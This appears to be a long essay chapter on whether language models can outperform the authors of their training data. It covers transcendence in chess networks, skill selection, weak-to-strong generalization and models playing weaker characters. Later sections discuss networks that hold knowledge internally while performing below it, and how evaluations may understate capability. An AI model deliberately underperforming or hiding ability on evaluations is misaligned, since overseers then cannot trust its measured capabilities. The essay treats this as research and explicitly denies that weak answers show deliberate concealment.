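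These forecasts also relied on prompts and research added to the predictor. Metaculus gave its own bots a news summary and a prompt that began "You are a professional forecaster interviewing for a job", with instructions to describe how the event might happen and how it might not before giving a probability. Metaculus was asking for a character and giving it a method that works for people. The leading bots from other teams used more elaborate research and often combined several models. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT are about six months behind such specialised systems. He thinks AI now equals or beats the best people at ordinary forecasting questions, but considers it an open question how well this carries over to conditional ones, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Planning depends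 on conditional forecasts because it requires comparing what would happen under different choices.

### Breadth of knowledge

The models' clearest advantage over individual people is that they learn from far more text. Someone who read 300 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 2.6 billion words in 50 years. Pretraining on trillions of tokens covers at least several hundred times as much.

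Human experts cope with limited memory by specialising. A hospital treating a patient with a heart implant and a rare infection may call in two specialists, and each has to work out which parts of their knowledge the other needs. A language model uses one set of weights for both subjects, so a single answer can draw on both without a consultation. The model must have both kinds of knowledge to combine them, and combining them might produce answers that neither specialist could give, but recalling what each specialist knows is not enough.

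Few tests compare models with experts in many fields at once. BrainBench did this on a small scale, and the models beat the experts in all five of its branches of neuroscience. Tests of academic knowledge also keep becoming too easy. In September 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from its main index because the best models had saturated it. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the saturated questions in AA-Omniscience, its own test of factual recall, with new ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had the best accuracy on the earlier version, at 67% (Artificial Analysis, *All evaluations*), but this can't be compared with scores on the harder version.

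AA-Omniscience also records what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of questions a model answered wrongly, as a share of all those it either answered wrongly or declined to answer. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 11%. That works out to about 5 wrong answers and 37 refusals per 100 questions. The hallucination rate was 4% for an earlier Gemini 4 model, Argon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

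The following month, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, but had a hallucination rate of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). At that rate, if it answered 60 out of 100 questions correctly, it would have given wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40. Someone relying on it would get more correct answers than from Gemini 4 Carbon, but also many more wrong ones.

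A model that knows more does not necessarily guess less. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest guessing rate, 1%, on the earlier version of the test. A model can get a low rate by declining nearly every question it would get wrong, even if it gets few right. How readily the Assistant admits ignorance is therefore partly a trait of the character, separate from how much the predictor has learned. This trait matters for any plan with many steps, because one invented fact can invalidate every later step that depends on it.

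A model that knows a great deal and rarely guesses may not be the best at long projects. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest overall score on AA-Omniscience in October, but it trailed at least three other models on AA-Briefcase, in which models work through linked tasks from projects that would take people several weeks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the models ahead of it, scored 13 points lower than Gemini on the firm's overall index. The predictor's superhuman recall gives a character more knowledge to use, but planning and invention also depend on how the character uses it, which tests of recall do not measure.

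## How a model can outperform every author it learned from

A model can produce better work than any author in its data even if none of them was exceptional. It may leave out mistakes that different people make in different places, or combine things that different people know. Zhang and colleagues, whose chess networks outplayed the people they learned from, call this *transcendence*. As in their averaging proof, let *R* be the expected quality of answers and *f*₁ to *f*ₖ the experts, and write *f̂* for the trained network. Transcendence means that

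*R*(*f̂*) > the largest *R*(*f*ᵢ).

A network outperforms every expert if it scores higher on the whole test than the best expert does. It can do this even if it answers only questions that at least one expert can answer, as long as no single expert can answer all of those questions.

The proof shows that a model can outperform the best expert it learned from only if it doesn't imitate the experts exactly, it samples at a temperature other than 1, or some experts are more likely than others to answer certain questions.

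### Low temperature as a vote

The easiest condition to change is the temperature. Suppose a question has eight possible answers, and each expert gives the right one 30% of the time and each of the seven wrong ones 10% of the time. A perfect imitator has the same probabilities, so at temperature 1 it is right 30% of the time. A temperature of *τ* raises each probability to the power 1/*τ* and rescales them to add up to 1. Lowering the temperature therefore favors the most probable answer, which here is the right one, and near zero the model gives it almost every time.

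This amounts to a vote in which the most common answer wins, so it fails when too many people make the same mistake. If 40% of the answers contain one misconception, 30% are right and the other 30% are spread evenly over the six remaining options, the misconception wins.

| Temperature | Right answers when errors are scattered | Right answers when 40% share a misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
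| 0.5 | 56% | 34% |
| 0.25 | 92% | 24% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

The last column shows a small gain at 0.5 because the scattered errors shrink faster than the popular one. On a long test with both kinds of question, the vote gets every question right except those with a popular misconception. It therefore beats the experts, who score 30%, as long as fewer than 70% of the questions have one. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that all sufficiently low temperatures produce transcendence exactly when a model that always picks the most probable answer would beat the best expert.

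A vote can work even with a single expert. If the expert knows the right answer but sometimes picks at random, a network trained only on that expert's answers can do better than the expert, because the random mistakes are spread across different answers. Training on several experts can also correct for experts who are usually wrong. Suppose two experts each give the right answer 40% of the time, but the first gives wrong answer A the other 60% of the time and the second gives wrong answer B. Near temperature zero, a network trained on either expert alone would always be wrong. A network trained on both would give the right answer a probability of 40% and each wrong answer 30%, so it would always be right.

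When an answer is longer than one token, the vote is over each next token rather than the whole answer, and this can change the result. Suppose a model writes a two-digit answer one digit at a time. In its training data, 35% of people gave the right answer, 51, while 50% gave wrong answers spread evenly from 40 to 49, and 15% gave answers starting with other digits. The answer 51 would win a vote over whole answers, but the most probable first digit is 4, so a model that always takes the most probable token starts with 4 and can no longer be right.

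### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory with their three chess networks, which they trained on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The games came from January to October 2023 and numbered about a billion before the researchers removed those with stronger players. Each network had about 50 million weights and learned to predict the next character in games written as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". Its training data did not include the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

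Each network then played 100 games against Stockfish at each of three levels, which the researchers rated at about 1550, 1840 and 2140 by playing them against bots on Lichess. A network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. The two networks that rose to about 1500 did so at a temperature of 0.001. They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts, and the network capped at 1500 never exceeded its cap.

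The gain came mostly from a few positions. Zhang and colleagues took 100 games by the network capped at 1000 and used Stockfish to estimate its chance of winning after each possible move. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised that chance by about 2 percentage points on average, from 37.8% to 39.95%, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits how weak players tend to play reasonably until they lose the game with one serious blunder. In a blog post about the work, Zhang and colleagues imagine a beginner playing in front of an auditorium of players rated 1000, who all shout suggestions. By always playing the loudest suggestion, the beginner avoids blunders that only a few of the players suggest.

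But removing blunders did not make the network play like an engine. It matched Stockfish's first choice on 29.6% of its moves, up from 22.6%. A vote can also suppress good moves. If only one player in fifty sees a winning sacrifice, lowering the temperature makes the network less likely to play it.

Zhang and colleagues took inspiration from an older network, Maia 1, which trained on games by players rated 1100 to 1200 and also plays at about 1500. Four different ranges of training data therefore produced roughly the same strength. Their explanation is that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble an error-prone player rated 2000. The stronger player presumably understands things that weaker players do not, and combining the weaker players' votes cannot supply that understanding.

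To check this, they measured how widely players' choices varied in about 3,000 common positions from each dataset. They used the entropy of the moves, which is 0 if everyone plays the same move, divided by its maximum for that number of legal moves. Variety fell as the rating cap rose, as they had expected. But three datasets are not much evidence, and only openings, endgames and the start of the middlegame contain positions common enough to measure.

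The size of the networks might also explain the plateau, because a network with 50 million weights may not be able to play much better than 1500 without seeing the board. Larger networks trained on better games are stronger. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, trained a network with 210 million weights on about a billion Lichess games between players rated 1800 or higher. Playing its most probable legal move each time, it scored 1837 against a strength-limited version of Stockfish. Further training on games by players rated at least 2200 raised this to 1890. These ratings use Stockfish's own scale, so they do not show whether the network outplayed the people it learned from, but they suggest that 1500 is not a general limit on learning chess by imitation.

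Zhang and colleagues also found that several language models answered reading-comprehension questions better at lower temperatures. They did not compare the models with the people who wrote the training text, so this result shows that removing noise helps, but not that the models outperformed those people. In their view, the chess result offers no evidence that a model can find novel solutions that a human expert could not devise.

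### Errors that people share

How much a model can gain from a vote among its authors depends on how much of their error is random. The forum post *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* illustrates the optimistic view with an experiment by Francis Galton. In it, 787 visitors to a fair in 1906 guessed the weight of an ox, and their median guess of 1,207 pounds was only 9 pounds too high. The post treats the individual errors as noise that cancelled out, and predicts that a language model trained on many authors will benefit in the same way.

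A little algebra shows what the crowd cannot fix. Suppose every guess is off by a shared amount *b* plus an independent random error with variance σ². The average of *n* guesses then has an expected squared error of

*b*² + σ²/*n*.

Averaging 787 guesses typically shrinks the random part of the error by a factor of 28 but leaves the shared part the same size. A commenter on the post raised this objection, arguing that the crowd makes superhuman reasoning possible in principle but that most human error might be bias. Other commenters said that an improbable choice of words may sometimes be creativity rather than noise. One recalled a venture capital firm whose policy was to reject any investment that all its partners favored.

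Groups of AI models depend on diversity in the same way. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), one model produced 12 candidate answers to each problem, and agreement among several different models decided which answer to keep. This worked better than the other practical ways of choosing because the models tended to make different mistakes. Voting could not reduce the error rate below a "shared-error floor" set by the mistakes they had in common.

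In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) let groups of language models discuss their answers before combining them. The tasks included estimating quantities in pictures, reviewing research papers and forecasting sports results. In groups that mixed models from different families, discussion reduced error more than averaging separate answers did. Groups of copies of one model gained nothing from discussion.

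### Learning from whoever knows

Popular misconceptions do less damage to a model's answers if the people who hold them write less about the subject than the people who know better. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this route to transcendence "skill selection", in which the model answers each question as the relevant specialists would. The other two routes it describes are "skill denoising", in which the vote cancels scattered errors, and "skill generalization", in which the model combines what different specialists know to answer a question that none of them could.

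Selection works even at temperature 1, because it drops the assumption that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. For example, if a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's, each scores 60% on a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields. If they write equally often about both fields, a perfect imitator also scores 60%. But if each specialist writes 80% of the text about their own field, the imitator scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. The network only has to learn what people usually write about each subject, without being told who the experts are.

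Abreu and colleagues prove what this requires when there are two experts, *a* and *b*. Let *r*ₐ(*x*) and *r*_b(*x*) be the quality of their answers to question *x*, and let *g*(*a*|*x*) and *g*(*b*|*x*) be the probabilities that a text about *x* came from each of them. An exact imitator can outperform both experts only if

E[(*r*ₐ(*x*) − *r*_b(*x*)) × (*g*(*a*|*x*) − *g*(*b*|*x*))] > 0,

where E is the average over the test questions. In other words, each expert has to write relatively more where they are relatively better. In the example, the product is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 in both fields, so the condition holds.

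The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose the lawyer is right 90% of the time in both fields, while the cryptographer is right 80% of the time about cryptography and 30% of the time about law. If the lawyer still writes 80% of the legal text and 20% of the text about cryptography, the product is 0.36 for law and −0.06 for cryptography. The average is positive, but the imitator is right only 80% of the time, and no way of selecting between the two could beat the lawyer, who is better in both fields.

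To test all three routes, Abreu and colleagues needed to control what each expert knew. They created about 54,500 facts about 25,000 invented people, places and things, so that no model could have encountered the facts before. Each simulated expert had its own version of the collection, with some facts true and others false. The researchers generated paragraphs of simple sentences from each expert's version and trained a pretrained GPT-2 model on them. They then tested whether the model could complete each true sentence.

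With 100 experts who each had 20% of the facts right, denoising let the model complete over 80% of the sentences correctly when it always chose the most probable token. At temperature 1, it did about as well as a single expert. The researchers drew each expert's errors independently, which helps explain the result. On average, about 20 experts had a given fact right, while the errors of the other 80 were scattered over many different falsehoods. People who learn from the same books and websites will make errors that are less independent.

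To test selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and let each expert know some clusters better than others. An expert who was right about a share *s* of a cluster's facts wrote down each fact in that cluster with probability *αs* + (1 − *α*). At *α* = 1, experts wrote nothing about clusters they knew nothing about, while at *α* = 0.8 they wrote down one in five of those facts. The model's accuracy rose with *α*, and with enough experts it was almost perfect even when each knew only 1% of the facts.

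A model can come close to the pooled knowledge of the authors it learned from if the people who know a subject also write most of the text about it. This seems likely for cryptography, which few people discuss unless they have studied it. It is much less likely for diets or the causes of inflation, where laypeople may write far more than specialists and the specialists may disagree.

### Answers that nobody wrote

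Denoising and selection leave a model with answers that at least some of the authors it learned from gave. Combining what different authors know can also let it answer questions that none of them could. Suppose one author knows who wrote a film's screenplay, and another knows which award that screenwriter won. Neither can name the award that the film's screenwriter won, but a model that learned from both might be able to.

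Abreu and colleagues tested this with "two-hop" questions of this kind. Each simulated expert now knew a single cluster of facts and made no errors. The researchers trained a larger model, with a billion weights, on the experts' paragraphs and on 80,000 two-hop facts, each within a single expert's knowledge, to teach it the format. They then asked it two-hop questions that combined facts from two different experts. No expert could have answered these questions, and the answers were not in the training data.

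The model got 34% right. Naming the most common answer of the right type, without using the first fact, would have scored 20%. Accuracy rose steadily as the researchers added more two-hop examples, and it reached 37% when they also rephrased the single facts in several ways. The model knew almost all of the single facts, so it failed mainly because it didn't combine them.

In an appendix, they explain why a network might learn to combine facts at all. It could memorize each two-hop answer separately, which requires as many table entries as there are examples. Or it could store only the single facts and look up two in succession, which requires one entry per fact plus some fixed cost for the extra step. If networks prefer simpler solutions, they should switch to the second method once

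number of two-hop examples ≥ number of single facts + cost of combining.

The experiment had 80,000 two-hop examples and about 54,500 single facts, so the condition holds unless combining facts takes more than about 25,500 entries. The model still answered only a third of the new questions, which suggests that real training does not reliably find the simplest solution.

Letting the model write down the intermediate step helped much more. It got over 60% right when it named the screenwriter before the award. Each step is then a question that some expert could answer, which turns the generalization problem into an easier selection problem.

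These experiments are the clearest case of a model trained by imitation giving correct answers that no author in its training data knew. The questions were simple, though, and each answer followed from two facts the model had already learned. The approach isn't limited to trivia. If one research team has shown that a drug lowers a certain hormone and another has shown that the hormone worsens a disease, a reader of both papers can propose the drug as a treatment, even if neither team has thought of it. Nobody has read more than a small part of the scientific literature, so it may contain many such combinations.

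The proposal would still need testing, because hypotheses that follow from published facts can be false. Some discoveries also depend on ideas or observations that no combination of existing facts supplies. Abreu and colleagues call this "skill discovery" and note that their three routes do not cover it.

### When a student outgrows a weaker teacher

In the chess experiment, the weak players' games were all that the networks had to learn from. A large language model can bring knowledge from elsewhere to data from weak sources, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* measures how much this helps. The OpenAI team first trained a small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on these labels, errors included, and trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do. Their measure of success is the share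 of the gap that the student closes:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct labels 90%, the student has closed half the gap.

With a teacher at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically closed about half the gap on a range of language tasks. It closed nearly 80% when the team also rewarded confident predictions. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu et al., 2025) gives a theoretical reason why confidence might help. It suggests that a student is more likely to beat its teacher when it concentrates its probabilities on fewer answers, which a low temperature also does. But GPT-4's gains were uneven, and were particularly poor when it had to learn which chatbot replies people prefer.

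A 2025 forum post, also called *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, uses an analogy to explain why a powerful student trained to copy a weak teacher does not simply copy it. The student is like someone learning from a textbook full of typos. If the student considers only grammatical sentences, the typos look like noise, and it learns something close to a corrected edition. According to the post, this should stop working when the student becomes much stronger than the teacher, because a student that models its teacher well enough will eventually learn to predict the typos too, given enough text.

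Mathematical work on simple networks supports both halves of this account. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study a narrow teacher and an infinitely wide student. They measure error on a scale where a network that has learned nothing scores 1 and a perfect one scores 0. In a formula that closely matches their simulations, the student's error is never less than the square of the teacher's:

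student's error ≥ (teacher's error)².

A student can therefore eliminate a larger proportion of a good teacher's error than of a bad teacher's. If the teacher's error is 0.1, the student's could be 0.01, but if the teacher's error is 0.9, the student's cannot be below 0.81.

Students reach this limit only in favorable cases. They learn the main pattern in the teacher's labels first and the teacher's mistakes later, so training has to stop in between. If it continues indefinitely, the student copies the teacher exactly. When the pattern has several components that take different times to learn, no single stopping point works for all of them, and the improvement is smaller. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) reports a similar danger in another type of network. With plenty of data, the student corrected its teacher's labels early in training, but further training could make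 it worse.

The effect does not always require a student bigger than its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines students with the same capacity as their teachers. A student trained on a limited number of the teacher's labels may retain more of the useful signal than of the noise, or the reverse, depending on the number. When the effect occurs, it can be substantial. In the models that *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) analyses, the student's error can fall faster than the teacher's as the scale of training grows.

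For language models, most of the advantage seems to come from pretraining. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested hundreds of versions of two families of open models, saved at different points in pretraining. Only later versions outperformed their weak teachers, and the change was abrupt. In their mathematical model of this, pretraining brings the student close enough to the right solution for the teacher's labels to pull it closer still. The improvement then levels off at a point that depends on the teacher's systematic errors.

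Weak-to-strong generalization is poor evidence that a model can exceed its training data as a whole, because GPT-4 could do better than GPT-2's labels by drawing on pretraining text that already contained many examples of people doing such tasks well. The OpenAI team calls this "pretraining leakage" and warns that superhuman abilities may be harder to bring out, since the text contains no direct examples of them. According to the forum post, a student model that became superhuman by training on a weaker model's labels would have to rely on something other than familiar human patterns, perhaps on how the network tends to generalize.

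The team also warns that future models may copy human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 copied its weaker teacher's. GPT-4 may not have learned to recognize the kinds of mistakes a GPT-2-level model makes, which would have made them hard to copy. Future models will have learned a great deal about how people think and where they go wrong, so when people train them on human judgments, the easiest way to fit those judgments may be to predict what a person would conclude, mistakes included.

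## Why a capable model may play a less capable character

A network that predicts people's mistakes well will also make those mistakes when it plays those people, like Yudkowsky's actress in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. A weak character is therefore poor evidence of a weak network, but it isn't evidence of a strong one either. We need other evidence to tell whether the network is more capable than its character.

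### How a predictor settles on a level of skill

*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes an imaginary encyclopedia written by a committee whose members hold conflicting beliefs, with one author for each article. The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, although some of its authors are consistent. So to predict the rest of an article, a model has to infer from the opening what kind of author wrote it and then continue with what that author believes.

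The same reasoning applies to skill. If *a* stands for a possible author, the best prediction of the next token is

*P*(next | text) = Σₐ *P*(*a* | text) × *P*(next | *a*, text).

Each author's likely next token counts in proportion to how probable that author is, given the text so far.

Suppose half the games in a collection are by strong players, who find the best move in a certain kind of position 90% of the time, and half are by weak players, who find it 40% of the time. At the start of a game, the predictor should give the best move in such a position a 65% probability. Now suppose the player gets two of these positions wrong. A strong player would do that 1% of the time and a weak player 36% of the time, so the player is almost certainly weak, and the probability of the best move in the next such position falls to 41%. The predictor can still find the best move just as easily, but it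 now predicts that the player will probably miss it.

A low temperature would bring the best move back only if no single mistake is more common among weak players.

Yudkowsky guesses that working out exactly who is talking is harder than talking like them. If he is right, much of a strong predictor's ability goes into choosing the character and doesn't show in what the character does.

### When the extra skill reaches the page

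A predictor's extra skill does show when the text records a correct result that was hard to foresee, such as a factorization or the outcome of an experiment. Polished writing is similar. Yudkowsky gives the example of a rap battle that takes a person an hour to write. A network that could predict it in real time could play a character who improvises lyrics of the same quality.

A model's extra skill doesn't show when the text records a fallible attempt, such as a weak student's exam paper. The model gives the right answer a low probability, even if it could easily work that answer out.

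Before an election, columnists say who they think will win, and afterwards newspapers report who did. A network continuing a column should predict the columnist's opinion, including any wishful thinking, while a network continuing a news report should predict the actual winner. Someone who wants the network's best forecast may therefore do better to ask it to continue a news report rather than a column.

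Even so, a single sample may not reveal much. If a network assigns a 70% probability to a drug working, at temperature 1 it will write a results section announcing success 70% of the time and failure the other 30%, perhaps in the same confident tone. Neither version states the 70%, which is the useful forecast. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem on BrainBench by comparing the probabilities that models assigned to finished abstracts.

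### Evidence from code and chess

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) provides some early evidence that models match the skill of the text they continue. It reports that Codex, a model trained on Python programs, wrote buggier code when the prompt contained subtle bugs, even with an instruction to write correct code. Its results after clean prompts showed that it could do better. The researchers thought that confusion caused by the buggy prompts was unlikely to be a large factor. The bugs were ordinary slips, such as off-by-one errors, and the training data contained plenty of poor code.

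*Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that larger versions of Codex wrote more correct code after buggy prompts than smaller ones did, but that the gap in correctness between buggy and clean prompts grew with size. We would expect this if larger models are better at judging from code how careful its author was. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) found that code models tend to reproduce programmers' original bugs rather than the later fixes, even though their training data contained fewer of the bugs than the fixes overall.

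Chess allows a cleaner test because the players have ratings. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a network with 50 million weights on 16 million Lichess games without giving it the ratings. He then used linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a particular fact from the numbers inside a network as it runs. A probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. On a network with random weights, the best probe reached only 69.3%. The trained network had therefore learned to estimate skill, although its only task was to predict the next character of the game.

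Karvonen also tested whether changing this estimate changed the network's play. He averaged the network's internal numbers over 2,000 games by strong players, did the same for 2,000 games by weak players, and took the difference. Adding this difference to those numbers as the network runs should make it continue as if the players were stronger, and subtracting it as if they were weaker. The network then played 5,000 games in each condition against Stockfish's lowest level, rated at about 1300. Some games began normally and others after 20 random moves. The table shows the share of points the network won, counting a draw as half a point.

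| Start of the game | Network unchanged | Skill estimate raised | Skill estimate lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The probe classed 99.4% of a sample of games with random openings as low-skill. The network seems to have treated the random moves as those of weak players and continued at their level, and raising its estimate of the players' skill seems to have restored much of its ability. After a normal opening, there was little lost ability to restore. The average game in the training data had a rating of 1690, above the network's own strength, so the network was probably already playing about as well as it could.

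*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens inside a network that plays below its best. Maia-2, a successor to Maia 1, takes a rating as part of its input and predicts the move a player with that rating would make, so the researchers could change the rating while keeping the position and the weights the same. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest rating setting and finds the best move at higher ones. They wanted to know whether the low setting stops the network from registering what matters in the position, or whether the network registers it but plays a bad move anyway.

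The evidence favors the second explanation. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as whether a piece is under threat, were about 96% accurate on average at every rating. Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the last layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into a choice of move. On new positions, this raised the share of best moves at ratings below 1200 from 14.4% to 82.8%. The share still reached 80.0% when they retrained the layer using only internal numbers from the highest rating. So the low ratings must leave most of the necessary information in place, in a form that a last layer trained at the highest rating can use.

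This doesn't mean a complete strong player is hidden inside the weak one. Jiao and colleagues trained a separate last layer for each concept, and at all but the lowest ratings these layers did worse than the original layer on positions that involved other concepts. The concepts also describe only the current board, and plans several moves long might depend on the setting in a different way.

Language models, too, can contain the right answer internally when their output is wrong. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt (*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, 2023). Probes could usually still find the right answer, especially in the middle layers. The researchers measured how well each method separated true answers from false ones, and the best method recovered 89% of the gap between truthful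 and untruthful contexts.

Mallen and colleagues created this gap on purpose, but *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) found one in models that nobody had trained to err. The models saw a few examples with wrong answers before being asked a question. Their early layers behaved much as they did after correct examples, and accuracy began to fall only beyond a certain layer. This may be partly because components in the late layers copy false answers from the examples, which would be a much cruder process than inferring that the author is incompetent.

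### Telling a model that it is an expert

If models adjust their skill to the apparent author, telling one that it is an expert might make it more accurate. Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, tried this with Vicuna-13B, an early open chatbot. They gave it multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from the MMLU test and asked which answer it would choose if it were a certain kind of person. It did best as an expert in the subject of the question, less well as an expert in a related subject, and worse still as an expert in an unrelated field.

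Other roles could make a model perform much worse. In another test, ChatGPT described types of car, and an image-recognition program used the descriptions to identify the cars in photographs. The program's accuracy was about 4% when ChatGPT wrote as a 2-year-old and 54.9% when it wrote as a 20-year-old.

The MMLU comparison included neutral roles such as "average student", but Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Principled Personas* that it lacked a control without any role, so it is hard to tell whether the expert roles helped or the other roles hurt. *Principled Personas* includes this control in its tests of nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Expert roles usually helped or made no significant difference. The best results came from giving Llama-3.1-70B a fairly specific expert role, chosen for each question by another model.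 It then improved on 37% of tasks and got significantly worse on none.

Across all the models, each step up in the role's education or specialisation added less than one percentage point to accuracy. But irrelevant details, such as a name or a favorite color, lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst cases.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) found that expert roles lowered MMLU scores from 71.6% to 68.0%, and to 66.3% when the description of the expert was long. One example asks for the probability that two dice add up to at least 3. Without a role, Mistral-7B correctly answered 35/36, since only a double one falls short. When told to act as a mathematics expert, it counted nine such outcomes. Hu and colleagues suspect that a role puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts. The roles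 did improve the model's scores for writing and for extracting information from text, where format and tone matter more.

Expert roles may also change how deep an answer is, which multiple-choice tests don't measure. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, took tasks from real conversations in which users had assigned the model a role, and gave them to eight models with and without the role. Another language model graded the answers. With the role, scores for expert depth rose by 18 to 20 points in four Qwen models and by 8 points in GPT-5.4, but hardly changed in Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Scores for factual correctness rose by up to 9 points in seven of the models and fell by almost 5 in Claude. All eight models scored 17 to 30 points lower on obeying strict instructions, such as avoiding commas. An expert role seems to change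 the kind of answer a model tries to write more reliably than whether the answer is right.

Karvonen's results suggest why these roles do so little for accuracy. Raising the skill estimate helped a lot when the game looked like it was played by weak players, but very little otherwise. Developers post-train chatbots to give good answers, so the Assistant is already a competent character and may have little to gain from being called an expert. A base model continuing a careless forum thread might gain much more, but these studies tested post-trained models.

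### Strong models in weak roles

Assistants are bad at playing someone who knows very little, although a good predictor should be able to do this if it is like a good actress. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared six models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils on a reading test. The prompt told each model to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old and warned that the pupil might not always be right. The pupils in the comparison group answered 68.7% of the questions correctly, while the models scored between 95.6% and 98.5%. Random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to the pupils' than any of the models did.

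The more capable models in the study were even less like the pupils. Balog and Bakken got more realistic results by having the model extract a limited number of statements from the text and then answer the questions from those statements alone.

Models also fail to stay in weak roles during conversation. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) analyses 130 conversations between teachers and simulated pupils, each with a written profile of what the pupil knew and misunderstood. It includes only conversations in which the model broke this profile at least once. Depending on the lesson, between 36.5% and 66.9% of these lapses involved knowledge or methods that the pupil should not have had. In recreations of such cases from a subtraction lesson, GPT-5.3-chat lapsed again 61.7% of the time when given only the teacher's question, and 90% when its instructions also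 contained the earlier conversation.

In this study, more capable models generally lapsed less, the opposite of what Balog and Bakken found. The prompts may explain the difference. Xu and colleagues spelled out the pupil's misconceptions, and a more capable model may be better at keeping to such a list, whereas Balog and Bakken left the model to work out which questions a child would get wrong. GPT-5.5 did not reliably lapse less when set to reason for longer, and in conversations it lapsed slightly more often.

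Even when a model plays a less capable character, its mistakes are often unrealistic. *SWIM* (2026) reports that a prompted model imitated weak student essays mainly with spelling and capitalisation errors and overly simple sentences. Training on real student essays made the sentence structure more realistic, but the writing was still too polished. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), models told to reason like students stayed fluent and coherent, while real students' reasoning was fragmented, uncertain and full of errors.

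In 2026 an independent researcher tested whether a newer model could imitate an older one. GPT-4o had answered 105 multiple-choice mathematics questions incorrectly when it responded without written reasoning. Answering normally, GPT-5.4 picked the same wrong option on 24 of them. When prompted to consider which errors GPT-4o would be likely to make and then give only a letter, it matched GPT-4o's answer on 52. Picking one of the three wrong options at random every time would have matched about 35, so GPT-5.4 had some ability to predict a weaker model's mistakes.

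But it was not imitating GPT-4o in particular. When the researcher changed only the model named in the prompt, GPT-5.4 kept the same answer on 197 of 211 questions on which the two named models had given different answers, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 202 of 209. They seem to have played a generic weaker model, if they played one at all. When the prompt asked Opus to first predict the older model's error, it usually predicted that the older model would solve the problem, and then gave the correct answer.

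Maia-2 plays weak characters far more convincingly because it trained on the actual moves of weak players and was penalized for predicting that they would play better than they did. Base models train on human errors in a similar way. Post-training then rewards the Assistant for being right, which probably makes it worse at making the mistakes a particular person would make. Assistants may therefore hide less of their ability when they play less capable characters than the actress comparison suggests.

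### A lower bound on the model's ability

A character's score on a test is only a lower bound on what the network can do, since another character might do better. Examples of characters making human mistakes therefore don't support the ceiling claim, because a much more capable predictor would make the same mistakes when playing the same people. Jiao and colleagues recommend that tests of AI systems vary the instructions and roles and check whether small interventions reveal better performance. They add that their results don't show that language models work like Maia-2, or that weak answers indicate deliberate concealment.

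A character's performance is a lower bound on what the network can do, but the network may not be able to do any better. If the network can't do a task, no role will help. Salewski and colleagues found no clear benefit from expert roles in subjects where Vicuna scored close to chance. Hu and colleagues found that giving models the role of a safety monitor raised the share of harmful requests they refused on one test from 53.2% to 70.9%. But two models that had stopped refusing after later training refused 0% of the time, whatever their role. Hu and colleagues conclude that a role can only amplify behavior that survived training.

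The same limit applies when a user prompts for more skill than anyone in the data has shown. The prompt changes what kind of author the network predicts, but it doesn't change the weights.

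## What happens when a model is asked for a character beyond its data

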